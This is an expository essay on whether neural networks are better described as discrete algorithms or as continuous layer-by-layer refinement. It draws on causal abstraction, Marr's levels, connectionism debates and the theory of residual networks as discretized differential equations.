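# Discrete algorithm or continuous refinement: whether the two descriptions of a neural network compete

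## What the two descriptions claim

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function turns an input into a useful output, such as a sentence into a guess at the next word, or an image into a label. A deep network computes this function through a series of layers. Each layer receives a vector of numbers (the activations) and outputs another. The vector at any point in the series is the network's hidden state at that point.

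Researchers describe a neural network's computation in two ways. Some treat the network as running an algorithm, with distinct variables and distinct steps. Others treat it as adjusting a representation a little at each layer, until a simple readout can give the answer. Whether these accounts compete depends on what each one claims, and researchers often state both too loosely to tell.

### The residual update

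In most current networks a layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds something to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state that layer l receives, and f_l is the function it has learned. A network of this form is called a residual network. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, is one. Each of its layers adds to the hidden state the output of an attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and then the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the initial vector for the input and the contributions of all the layers (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

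That sum is compatible with both descriptions and doesn't prove either, because it holds whatever the layers do. A layer can add a vector that strengthens what is already there, cancels it, or puts a new quantity into unused directions. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for these cases by measuring the angle between each layer's contribution and the state it is added to. They found signs of all three, at different depths, in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta.

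Since activations are numbers in a computer's memory, researchers can also intervene on them by pausing the computation, overwriting part of a hidden state, and running the remaining layers on the altered value.

### The network as an algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define an algorithm as a graph without cycles. Its nodes are input, intermediate and output variables, and a rule at each node computes its value from those of earlier nodes. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, retells a well-known example from the small language model GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". One group of attention heads (the units of an attention component) detects that "John" occurs twice, another suppresses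 the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name.

The algorithmic description makes three claims about a network. First, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the hidden state. Second, later layers compute the next variable from earlier ones according to the algorithm's rule. Third, overwriting the part of the hidden state that stands for a variable changes the network's output in the same way that overwriting the variable would change the algorithm's output. The third claim is the core of causal abstraction, a formal theory of when one causal model simplifies another.

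The claim that a network implements an algorithm can be weak or strong, depending on the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) deliberately leave open what counts as an algorithm, and their examples of computational models include Turing machines, Python programs and neural networks themselves. Under a definition this broad, every network implements an algorithm, because its own layers, run in order, count as one. The interesting claim is that the network implements a smaller algorithm that a person could follow. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe the goal of the field as intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of the low-level details.

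### The network as a refinement

An early statement of the other description came from Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They wanted to explain an awkward finding. If every layer built a new level of representation out of the previous one, deleting a layer should wreck the network, and in an ordinary 15-layer image classifier it does: the error rises to about 90%, close to chance with ten classes. In residual networks the same deletion does little harm. Greff and his co-authors proposed that successive layers estimate the same features again and again. In their notation the i-th unit of layer k, a_i^k, estimates a final value A_i, and it is right on average:

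E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0

An estimator can be right on average and still be very poor, so refinement also requires the estimates to improve. The description therefore claims that the layers in question work on the same quantity and that later layers have a better value for it. Small steps between layers don't establish either claim. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models that generate text by filling in masked words over several rounds. It also tests for refinement directly by applying the model's final readout to the hidden states of intermediate layers. Late layers predicted the eventual text much better than early ones. Because the test compares these predictions with the model's own final output, it measures convergence on the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

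### Three contrasts in one phrase

The phrase "discrete versus continuous" runs together three contrasts, and evidence on one of them need not bear on the others.

One difference between the two descriptions is whether they treat the network's states as discrete or continuous. A direction in the hidden state might take a few well-separated values, such as singular and plural, or it might vary over a range in which every difference matters to later layers. The architecture allows both. Boleda illustrates this with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Its output varies smoothly for inputs near zero and is almost binary for inputs far from zero. She argues that language models use both modes and everything in between.

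The two descriptions also differ in how they treat depth. If s is the fraction of the network already traversed, each of the L layers advances s by 1/L. If the updates shrink in proportion as layers are added, each residual update resembles a small step along a smooth path, and in the continuous-depth limit the hidden state follows a differential equation in s. The claim that a real network is close to this limit means that its neighboring layers do nearly the same thing to nearly the same state.

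Composition and refinement differ in what later layers do with earlier results. Csordás and colleagues ask whether deep language models combine features into higher-order computations that a shallow model could not perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

Whether a system is discrete or continuous doesn't determine whether it composes operations or refines a result. In a processor chip, voltages vary continuously in continuous time, yet the chip adds binary numbers and uses the sum in the next instruction, which is composition over discrete values. A program that sorts a list by swapping neighbors in the wrong order has discrete states and steps, but it only refines, because every swap leaves the list closer to sorted.

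### The square root of 2

Newton's method for the square root of 2 starts from a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x:

x → (x + 2/x)/2

Starting from 1, Newton's method for the square root of 2 gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216. This is an algorithm by any ordinary standard, with one variable and one rule that computes each value from the last. It is also a refinement, because each value estimates the square root of 2 and the error falls from about 0.086 to 0.0025 to 0.000002. "Algorithm" and "refinement" therefore do not exclude each other by definition, and showing that a network refines its estimates does not show that it runs no algorithm.

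The rule can be written in residual form, as x + f(x) with f(x) = (2/x − x)/2. A three-layer residual network would therefore carry out the calculation above if its hidden state were a single number and every layer used this f. Some designers build networks this way. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) presents a transformer in which each layer is one step of an iterative optimization method.

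Each step of the rule also involves composition, because the rule first computes the quotient 2/x and then uses it in the average. Whether one finds composition or refinement can therefore depend on how finely one divides the process. The continuous version of the rule is a different process. The differential equation dx/dt = (2/x − x)/2, started at 1, has the solution x(t) = √(2 − e^(−t)), which rises towards the square root of 2 and never passes it. At t = 1 it has reached 1.278, while the discrete rule has already overshot to 1.5. Both converge to the same number by different routes, so even where "algorithm" and "refinement" both apply, whether the process follows the continuous solution is still a factual question.

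### The continuous description is an idealization

A real network has a whole number of layers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) examines three language models with 32, 36 and 34 layers, and none of them has a state at layer 16½. A real network's activations are also discrete. In bfloat16, a common format for running language models, each number occupies 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 different values, and the representable numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. Newton's rule in this format, with rounding after every operation, gives 1.5, then 1.421875, then 1.4140625, and stays there.

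Rounding also disturbs the hidden states of working models. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that such differences can change which word a model outputs when two candidates are nearly tied. Khatri changed only the batch size, the number of inputs the hardware processes together, which can alter the order of the sums. In bfloat16, the hidden states at the end of the prompt moved by a median of about 1% of their length. The first generated token (a word or piece of a word) changed in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed in 25% of cases. In the more precise 32-bit format, no token changed. A theory of the hidden state's path that depends on differences well below 1% therefore explains little about such a model as people run it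 in bfloat16.

Theorems that hold in exact arithmetic can fail in floating-point arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, if a transformer receives no information about word order, reordering its input reorders its output in the same way. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that floating-point transformers can break this symmetry, because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of its terms. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that assuming arbitrary real numbers adds considerably to transformers' theoretical power, though many researchers regard this assumption as unrealistic.

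None of this settles the question in favor of the algorithmic description. Engineers model water as a continuous fluid although it consists of molecules, and the model is good wherever the molecules are small enough to ignore. The discreteness of bfloat16 is also the wrong kind for an algorithm about names in a sentence, which needs a few meaningful values rather than 65,536 that differ by rounding. The algorithmic description is an idealization too, since it ignores most of the differences between hidden states. Both descriptions need a stated error tolerance.

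### Rivals, levels or a division of labor

There are three positions on how the descriptions relate, and someone could reasonably hold one about states and another about depth.

Anyone who claims the descriptions are rivals has to produce an observation that one predicts and the other rules out, with both applied to the same layers at the same level of detail. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) derive such predictions in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. If layers compose, simple inputs should need fewer of them, and a deeper network should share its early layers with a shallower one and add new functions on top. If layers trace a smooth path, individual updates should shrink as the network gets deeper, and neighboring updates should point in similar directions. Evidence against composition would support a smooth path only if these were the only two possibilities,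 and the paper's results cast some doubt on that. Liu and colleagues found small updates in most middle layers of language models but only weak correlation between neighboring ones. They favor a third account, in which many layers noisily approximate the same transformation and their errors partly cancel, though they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

If the two descriptions belong to different levels, in the vision scientist David Marr's sense, both can be true of the same layers at once. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general recipe for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and a particular implementation of Adam is more specific still, but the three descriptions do not contradict one another. To show this for a trained network, one has to give the map between the levels. Wolpert (2025), in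 *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, defines the computation a physical system performs by such maps, between the system's evolution and that of an abstract machine. The map must group hidden states so that the current group and the input determine the next group, and interventions on the network must match interventions on the algorithm. The map must also be restricted in some way, since Sutter and colleagues prove that under fairly weak assumptions an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network.

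Recent work supports the levels view as it applies to states. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors in several kinds of network, including large language models, with vectors computed from an explicit symbolic structure, and behavior changed little. They also edited a representation so that "clever" described the lawyer in a sentence instead of the doctor, and the model then behaved as though it had read the edited sentence. This is good evidence that continuous vectors can carry discrete structure. An algorithmic description also needs the rules by which one layer's structure produces the next layer's, which these results don't establish.

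The remaining position assigns the descriptions to different layers or different tasks. Greff and colleagues already held a version of this position, in which layers within a stage of an image network refine one level of representation and a new level begins where the next stage changes the size of the state. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of the language model Llama 3.1 70B and found that layers in the first half strongly affect what later layers compute, whereas layers in the second half affect the prediction but have little effect on one another. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds a similar pattern in most of the protein models it examines, though the ESM3 family fits it less well. Liu and colleagues likewise allow that groups of layers may serve different functions even if the layers within a group only average.

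A defender of the mixed view needs to say where the border lies, using measurements that don't presuppose it, and which tasks move it. Otherwise the view is compatible with any result. In Llama 3.1 70B, the border does appear at about the same depth in several measures, which supports the view, although most of those measurements used only ten grade-school arithmetic problems. Csordás and colleagues also looked for a shift towards deeper layers on harder problems and found none, so for the pretrained models they tested, the evidence for a division by layer is stronger than the evidence for a division by difficulty.

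## Levels of description from Marr to the dynamical systems debate

Cognitive scientists argued about discrete rules and continuous change long before transformers existed. The usual way to reconcile the two is to assign them to different levels of description, an approach that comes from David Marr's work on vision. Marr explained the idea with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982).

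### A cash register at three levels

Marr's computational level covers what a device does and why. A cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them because a bill has to meet certain conditions. Buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item cancels its price. According to Marr, only addition meets all of these conditions.

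The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to that representation. To add 347 cents and 285 cents in decimal digits, a cash register can start from the right. 7 + 5 makes 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 makes 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1, and 3 + 2 + 1 makes 6. The total is 632. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil and a machine made of transistors can follow the same procedure.

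A claim about carrying and a claim about transistors don't compete because they describe different levels, but two claims about the procedure can. Suppose someone proposes that the register instead counts up from 347, one cent at a time, 285 times. Both procedures give the same total, but the register uses only one of them. A register that counts would take longer to add larger prices, while one that carries would be wrong by multiples of ten cents if its carry were broken. Marr and Tomaso Poggio published two competing algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Both were based on the same computational theory, but experiments on human perception ruled out the first and supported the second. Marr concluded more generally that different algorithms fail in different ways when they reach their limits or lack information they need.

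Claims at different levels can conflict too, because Marr's levels loosely constrain one another. An algorithm that needs a thousand steps, each depending on the one before, can't run in one pass through a network whose 32 layers each perform one such step.

Marr was less careful in answering the objection that a brain can't be like a computer because brains work in parallel and computers work serially. He replied that the distinction belongs to the algorithmic level and that programmers can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one. This shows that a serial computer could perform the brain's tasks, but not that the serial program describes the brain, because the rewritten program is a different algorithm for the same function.

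### Where refinement belongs

Refinement can be the algorithm itself, as in Newton's method for the square root of 2. The same number can also be computed with logarithms, by taking the natural logarithm of 2 (0.6931), halving it (0.3466), and exponentiating the result (1.4142). Unlike the intermediate numbers in Newton's method, 0.6931 and 0.3466 are not estimates of the square root. If one researcher said that a three-layer network computed square roots by Newton's method and another said that it used logarithms, distinguishing levels of description would not reconcile their claims, because both are about the algorithm.

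An experiment could settle the matter by adding 0.1 to an intermediate result. Adding it to Newton's first result changes 1.5 to 1.6, but the two remaining steps bring the answer back to 1.41425, an error of 0.00004. Adding it to the halved logarithm changes the answer to 1.563, because no later step corrects the error.

A system can also carry out a single step of an algorithm by refinement. When an electronic register carries a 1, a voltage climbs smoothly towards its final level, so "it carries a 1" and "the voltage approaches five volts" are both true. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives an example closer to neural networks. A symbolic program fetches an item from memory in one operation, whereas a network may reach the same result through many small numerical adjustments. In such cases the two descriptions differ only in level, provided that later steps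 use the settled value. If a later part of the circuit reads the voltage halfway up, an account in which the carry is either 0 or 1 will predict the wrong total.

The same process can be both an algorithm and an implementation detail. A program that finds the distance between two points squares the differences in their coordinates, adds the squares and takes the square root. If it uses Newton's method to take the root, that method is the algorithm for the root and an implementation detail of the distance program. The claim that "it is only a matter of level" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the algorithm. The number of levels also isn't fixed. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four, with a level for mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. A transformer's layer updates fit that extra level fairly well, since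 they are mathematical operations that many kinds of chip can perform.

### Symbolic rules as an approximation

Smolensky was writing about connectionism, the program of modeling thought with networks of simple numerical units. Its rival was the classical theory of mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that the mind is like a digital computer processing a symbolic language. Smolensky wanted to state connectionism in a form that made a real difference, but he did not claim to have shown that it was correct.

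His hypothesis concerns what he calls intuitive processing, which includes perception, fluent speech and practiced skill. The state of the system is a vector of numbers, one for each unit, and a differential equation governs how the vector changes over time. A concept such as "dog" corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A complete, formal and precise account of the system is then generally feasible only in terms of the units, not in terms of concepts and rules.

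Smolensky's example of what a rule leaves out is the past tense of "go". Young children say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". If a child had stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it would be odd to lose it. In a network, the same connections serve all the verbs. Connections that reliably produce "went" when the network knows a few mostly irregular verbs can fail after it learns many regular ones, which push the output towards "-ed". The rule describes the early network correctly as long as its vocabulary stays the same.

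Smolensky knew the objection that symbol processors and continuous systems can simulate each other. A digital computer is physically a continuous system that behaves like a symbol processor, and researchers use digital computers to simulate networks. He did not find the objection convincing, because when a symbolic program simulates a network, its symbols stand for activations and connection strengths, not for dogs or verbs. Being able to write such a program therefore does not show that the network follows rules about dogs or verbs.

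Smolensky compared symbolic and network models to classical and quantum mechanics, where the first approximates the large-scale behavior of the second. He rejected the comparison with a program and its compiled version, where the higher-level account is exact. On this view, the two descriptions conflict only when the symbolic one is treated as a full account of behavior rather than an approximation.

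The analogy with physics favors the symbolic description, but caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, also predicted a good deal correctly even though no such fluid exists. Good predictions alone can't show whether a network's symbols are more like the orbits of classical mechanics or more like caloric. To tell, researchers have to identify the pattern that supposedly makes up a symbol, change it, and see whether the behavior changes as the rule requires.

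### The charge of mere implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, defended the symbolic view of the mind. Their main argument starts from the fact that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The classical explanation is that thoughts have parts and mental processes depend on how those parts are combined, so anyone who can build one of these thoughts can build the other. If a network's representations lack this structure, the pairing of abilities looks like an accident; if they have it, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, the network is one way of implementing a classical symbol system, and its numerical details matter no more to psychology than a computer's wiring does to a programmer.

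Smolensky accepted that this outcome would be a defeat. He rejected the hypothesis that valid network models merely implement symbolic programs that give exact and complete accounts at the level of concepts. The disagreement is over whether the symbolic accounts are exact and complete. If the rules predict everything about behavior that psychologists want to explain, the network is only an implementation. But if the mistakes, the order of learning or the effects of context depend on the numerical details, as in the example of "went", the symbolic account leaves out things that psychologists need.

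So Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if it succeeds, shows that the network must have symbolic structure, but not that symbolic rules determine what happens next. The vector-replacement experiments by McCoy and colleagues bear on whether current networks have such structure. Smolensky would want to examine the small changes in behavior that the replacement still caused.

### The Watt governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder went further and argued that some systems do their job without running any algorithm. His example was the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at constant speed when its load and steam pressure varied. An engineer with a computer in mind would split the task into steps: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to turn the steam valve, turn it, and repeat. Watt instead geared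 a vertical spindle to the engine and hung two weighted arms from it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from them closes the valve.

If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine, the arms obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where n is the gear ratio, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r a measure of friction. At a steady speed the arms come to rest where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). With arms half a meter long, that is about 38° if the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6. A second equation, for the engine, makes the change in ω depend on θ through the valve. Each quantity therefore influences the other at every moment.

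Van Gelder's example refutes one algorithmic description of Watt's governor. No part of the governor stores the difference between the actual and desired speeds, so nobody can change that variable and watch the valve respond. A machine that ran the stepwise algorithm might also keep an engine steady, but only the equation correctly describes Watt's. The example proves that such systems exist, but it can't show that brains or language models are among them.

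A common reply is that the governor does compute, because the angle of its arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder answered that the angle has a simple correspondence to the speed only when the engine is running steadily, and that the equations already explain everything the word "represents" was supposed to explain. Even if the angle is a representation, the governor still lacks the separate steps of measuring, comparing and calculating.

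He added that any division of the governor's changes into distinct operations would be arbitrary. That point doesn't apply to a transformer, whose designers divided its work into layers. The layers need not match the steps of an interesting algorithm, but they give a researcher a natural place to start.

### Discrete descriptions of continuous processes

Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, challenged van Gelder's position on different grounds, arguing that what matters for cognition in the brain isn't continuous. He defines a system as discrete in time, relative to a chosen time step, if its state stays constant within each step, and as discrete in state, relative to a chosen spacing, if its values are multiples of that spacing. He allows a small margin in both cases because real systems take time to change.

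Eliasmith concluded from the noise in neural signals that the brain is discrete at a time step of about a millisecond. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. If the exact moment of a spike mattered, each spike would carry unlimited information. At ten spikes a second, the theoretical maximum is between 5 and 6 bits per spike with timing recorded to the nearest 5 milliseconds, almost 15 bits at 10 microseconds, and still more at finer resolutions. But synapses are unreliable and nerve fibers add jitter. Eliasmith cited measurements in which neurons coded most efficiently at a resolution of 0.4 milliseconds and finer timing did not help.

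In *Discreteness and Relevance* (2002), Eliasmith stated the conclusion more carefully. The process in the brain may well be continuous, but a complete characterization of it can be discrete. A transistor's output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, so engineers can use it as an amplifier as well as a switch. In a digital chip, they keep the noise low enough to treat the transistor as always being in one of two states, and this description loses nothing about the chip's information processing.

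The distinction is sound, but the argument from noise proves less than the transistor example suggests. Noise limits how many signals a receiver can tell apart, but it doesn't sort them into separate groups, and a voltage with moderate noise can still vary evenly over its whole range. Engineers build chips so that the two states stay apart and each step depends only on the state before it. Limited precision alone does not guarantee this second property, called closure. A millisecond-by-millisecond description is also not an algorithm that a person could follow. Eliasmith left open whether the brain is discrete at any higher level, and he criticized symbolic models that assume steps of ten milliseconds or more without good evidence. A discrete description of a neural network can therefore be complete and still contain far too much detail to count as a simple algorithm.

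Eliasmith also assumed, as many people do, that "analog" means continuous and "digital" means discrete. The philosopher Corey Maley rejects both assumptions in a 2022 essay on analog computation. In his account, an analog device represents one magnitude with another, as when a taller column of mercury stands for a higher temperature, while a digital device represents a number by its digits. To store 29, a digital computer sets five voltages to stand for the binary digits 11101, while an analog computer can set one voltage to 29 volts. Some analog computers contained rotating parts that produced a voltage with sudden jumps, but they were still analog because six volts stood for six.

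On this definition, a neuron that fires faster as the elbow bends further is an analog representation, even if its firing rate can take only a few values. Eliasmith and Maley can therefore agree about every measurement of a brain while Eliasmith calls it digital and Maley calls it analog. Maley includes the angle of an armature among the magnitudes that mechanical analog computers used, so van Gelder's governor could count as a computer even though it moves smoothly. Whether it does still depends on whether its arms represent the speed. Similarly, if a hidden state takes only a few values along some direction, those values could work either like digits or like marks on a scale.

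### Circuits and state spaces

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about what explains behavior. On the Sherringtonian view, named for Charles Sherrington's work on reflexes, particular neurons and the connections between them explain behavior. On the Hopfieldian view, named for the physicist John Hopfield, the activity of a whole population of neurons does. Researchers treat that activity as a point moving through a space, often one with few dimensions, and single neurons matter only through their contribution to its motion.

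Marr's levels do not separate these views, because both describe the algorithm as well as the physical parts. Both apply, for example, to experiments in which monkeys watch a field of moving dots and indicate the main direction of movement with their eyes. In the circuit account, neurons in one area respond to motion and send signals to neurons in a second area, which add up the evidence until it passes a threshold. Many neurons in the second area do not add up evidence individually, but the sum appears when researchers combine their activity. That favors the population account, though a defender of circuits can still ask which connections produce the combined pattern.

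Anyone can redescribe a circuit as motion through a space of activity, so finding a smooth path in that space is not evidence against the circuit. Eliasmith had a related worry that, in models with few dimensions, it isn't clear how to choose the dimensions on principle or whether they keep the information the neurons carry. Motion through a continuous space can also produce discrete outcomes. A space can contain several basins, regions from which the state always settles to the same end point, and a decision may be a matter of which basin the state enters.

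Both kinds of account apply to transformers. The explanation of how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John is a circuit account because it names three groups of attention heads. A plot of the hidden state from layer to layer is a population account. The two conflict only if they differ on whether it matters which heads produce the answer. Researchers could test whether it matters by disabling the named heads and checking whether other heads restore the same hidden-state path and the same answer.

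## Residual networks as discretized differential equations

A residual network adds an update to its hidden state at every layer, much as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, adds an update to its current estimate at every time step. If a deep residual network approximates a differential equation in this way, its hidden state should stay close to a smooth path. Whether it does depends on the size of the updates and on how the weights change from layer to layer.

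### From layers to time steps

The derivation starts from the residual update with a factor 1/L in front of it, where L is the number of layers:

h(l+1) = h(l) + (1/L) f(h(l), θ_l)

Here θ_l stands for the weights of layer l. Now let layer l sit at time t = l/L, so that the network runs from time 0 to time 1 and each layer takes 1/L. Subtracting h(l) from both sides and dividing by 1/L gives

[h(t + 1/L) − h(t)] / (1/L) = f(h(t), θ(t))

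The left side is the hidden state's average rate of change across one layer. If the state follows a smooth path as L grows, this average tends to a derivative, and the network tends to the differential equation

dh/dt = f(h(t), θ(t))

Euler's method solves this equation by repeatedly computing the velocity f at the current point and moving in a straight line for a time 1/L. Each step is one residual layer. Li and Shi (2017), in *A Flow Model of Neural Networks*, went the other way, from a differential equation to a residual network. They noted that networks obtained this way are a special case, because their updates are small compared with the hidden state and neighboring blocks have nearly the same weights.

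The equation dh/dt = −h, starting from h = 1, has the exact solution e^(−t), which is 0.368 at time 1. In the matching residual network with L layers, each layer subtracts a fraction 1/L of the current state, so the output is (1 − 1/L)^L. That is 0.316 for 4 layers, 0.349 for 10 and 0.366 for 100. The error is roughly 0.2/L, so ten times as many layers make it about ten times smaller.

Without the factor 1/L, extra layers would carry the state further along instead of tracing the same path more finely. If every layer subtracted a quarter of the state regardless of depth, 4 layers would still give 0.316, but 10 would give 0.056 and 100 would give practically zero. Ordinary residual networks don't have this factor, so their updates are smaller in deeper networks only if the initial weights or training make them so.

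A neural ODE replaces the layers with a velocity learned as a function of state and time, and a numerical solver computes the state at time 1. This can save memory during training, because the solver can run the equation backwards to recompute the hidden states, which a layered network normally has to store at every layer. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give the example of a 152-layer image classifier that needs about 22 gibibytes to compute its gradients, though its parameters take up only about 220 mebibytes. They also acknowledge that neural ODEs had failed to compete with residual networks on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Whether neural ODEs succeed in practice is a separate question from the continuous-depth limit, which concerns what ordinary residual networks approach as depth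 increases.

### Why the weights must vary smoothly

The simplest version of the limit has three requirements. The updates must shrink like 1/L. The function f must be Lipschitz in the hidden state, which means that two updates differ by at most a fixed multiple K of the difference between the states. The weights must vary smoothly with depth, so that layer l takes its weights from a smooth function θ(t) at t = l/L, with the same θ for every L. For such networks, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* that the output differs from the neural ODE's by at most a constant divided by L.

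Sander and colleagues asked what happens without the assumption of smooth weights. For a given network, they choose a smooth velocity function that agrees with every layer at that layer's own time and fills in the times between. The distance between the network and the resulting flow is then at most

C (e^K − 1) / (2KL)

where C is the largest rate at which the velocity changes along the flow. In the example dh/dt = −h both K and C are 1, so the bound is 0.86/L. For ten layers that allows an error of 0.086, and the actual error is 0.019.

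If neighboring layers have quite different weights, the velocity has to change by a fixed amount within a time of 1/L, so C grows in proportion to L and cancels the 1/L in the bound. Sander and colleagues illustrate this with weights that alternate between 1 and −1 and an update equal to the square of the weight. The square is always 1, so each of the L layers adds 1/L, and a network that starts at 0 ends at 1. If the continuous version moves the weight in a straight line from 1 to −1 and back, the weight keeps passing through zero and its square averages 1/3. The flow therefore ends at 1/3, which is 2/3 away from the network's output at every depth.

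This example depends on how one fills in the times between layers. Interpolating the updates instead of the weights gives a constant velocity of 1 and the right answer. Sander and colleagues have another counterexample for interpolated updates, in which layer l adds l/L and the gap stays at 1/2. In that example, however, the updates grow without limit as the network gets deeper. Their result therefore shows that adding layers doesn't guarantee closeness to a flow, but a network with irregular weights may still have a flow near it.

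A flow can't represent every function. Suppose the hidden state is a single number. Two paths of a flow can't cross, because if they met they would have the same position and velocity and would stay together. A flow on a line therefore keeps its inputs in order. The function −x²/2 reverses the order of positive inputs, sending 1 to −0.5 and 2 to −2. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer residual networks on one-dimensional functions. A network that learned x²/2 had smooth paths that did not intersect, while one that learned −x²/2 had jagged paths that did. This obstacle is much weaker for the hidden states of real networks, which consist of thousands of numbers, because paths can go around each other in two or more dimensions.

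### Independent weights and random walks

Training usually starts from independent random weights, so neighboring layers are initially unrelated. In the simplest model of this, each layer changes the state by a scaling factor times +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. The sum of L such random signs is typically about √L in size. With a factor of 1/L, the total change is therefore about 1/√L, which is 0.1 for 100 layers and 0.01 for 10,000, and in the limit of infinite depth the state does not move. With a factor of 1/√L, the total change is about 1 for any number of layers, and the path tends to Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle jittering in a fluid.

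A Brownian path is continuous but has no velocity. In a time of 1/L it moves by about 1/√L, so its average speed over that time is about √L, which grows without limit as the interval shrinks. No equation of the form dh/dt = f(h, t) can therefore describe the path. A stochastic differential equation such as dh = g(h) dW can, because it gives the change in h in terms of the increments dW of a Brownian motion. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) states that a factor of 1/L leads to an ordinary differential equation, while a factor of 1/√L with independent normally distributed weights leads to a stochastic one. For factors in between, 1/L^α with α above 1/2, *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) cites earlier proofs that residual networks still have a deterministic limit.

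With the larger factor, the outcome depends heavily on the random weights. Suppose each of 100 layers multiplies the state by either 1.1 or 0.9, again by coin toss. Starting from 1, a network with 55 increases and 45 decreases ends at 1.65, while one with the reverse ends at 0.22. Both splits are ordinary for 100 coin tosses, and adding layers while shrinking the steps in proportion to 1/√L does not make these outcomes converge.

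"Stochastic" here refers to the draw of the initial weights. Once the weights are fixed, the same input takes the same path every time, apart from rounding.

### What trained networks tend to

Training changes the weights, so a trained network may approach a different limit as depth grows than one with random weights. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained residual networks at many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and measured how the weights changed with depth. They learned the scaling factor during training instead of fixing it at 1/L. They found three patterns, none of which matched the standard assumptions behind neural ODEs.

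In the first group of networks, the layers used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The weights did vary smoothly from layer to layer, but they also shrank as the network got deeper. On an artificial data set, the scaling factor fell like L^(−0.7) and the weights like L^(−0.3), which together make 1/L. Because the input to tanh shrinks towards zero, where tanh(x) is almost equal to x, the nonlinearity disappears in the limit. Cohen and colleagues prove that under these conditions the hidden state tends to the solution of

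dh/dt = A(t) h + b(t)

This is an ordinary differential equation, but unlike the expected one, it does not contain tanh. In the limit, the whole stack of layers can compute only a linear function of its input plus a constant.

Networks with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, behaved differently. Their trained weights had a smooth part and an irregular part that resembled the steps of a random walk. When Cohen and colleagues removed the irregular part, the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, became about ten times larger. The same operation did not harm the tanh networks. This is the best evidence in the paper against a smooth description of the ReLU networks, because it shows that differences between neighboring layers contributed to the result. A stochastic equation fits the ReLU networks better, though the proof that networks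 approach such an equation as layers are added assumes a smooth function, and ReLU has a corner at zero.

The convolutional networks, a standard type for images, fitted neither kind of equation. Their largest weights hardly shrank with depth, and the results suggested that a limited number of weights stayed large while the rest became small. A layer that makes a large change on its own is a jump, which a continuous path cannot contain. Cohen and colleagues trained these networks only at depths from 8 to 121 and on one data set, so their limit as depth grows is less certain than that of the very deep networks, but they are the closest of the three groups to networks people use.

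### When training keeps the weights smooth

Training should preserve smoothness if the network has it at the start. Two neighboring layers with similar weights receive nearly the same hidden state and nearly the same gradient, which determines how each weight changes, so their weights change in nearly the same way and stay similar. Sander and colleagues prove this for networks whose layers are linear. If the initial loss is small enough and neighboring weights start within a constant times 1/L of each other, they stay that close throughout training, and the network tends to a neural ODE at a rate of 1/L.

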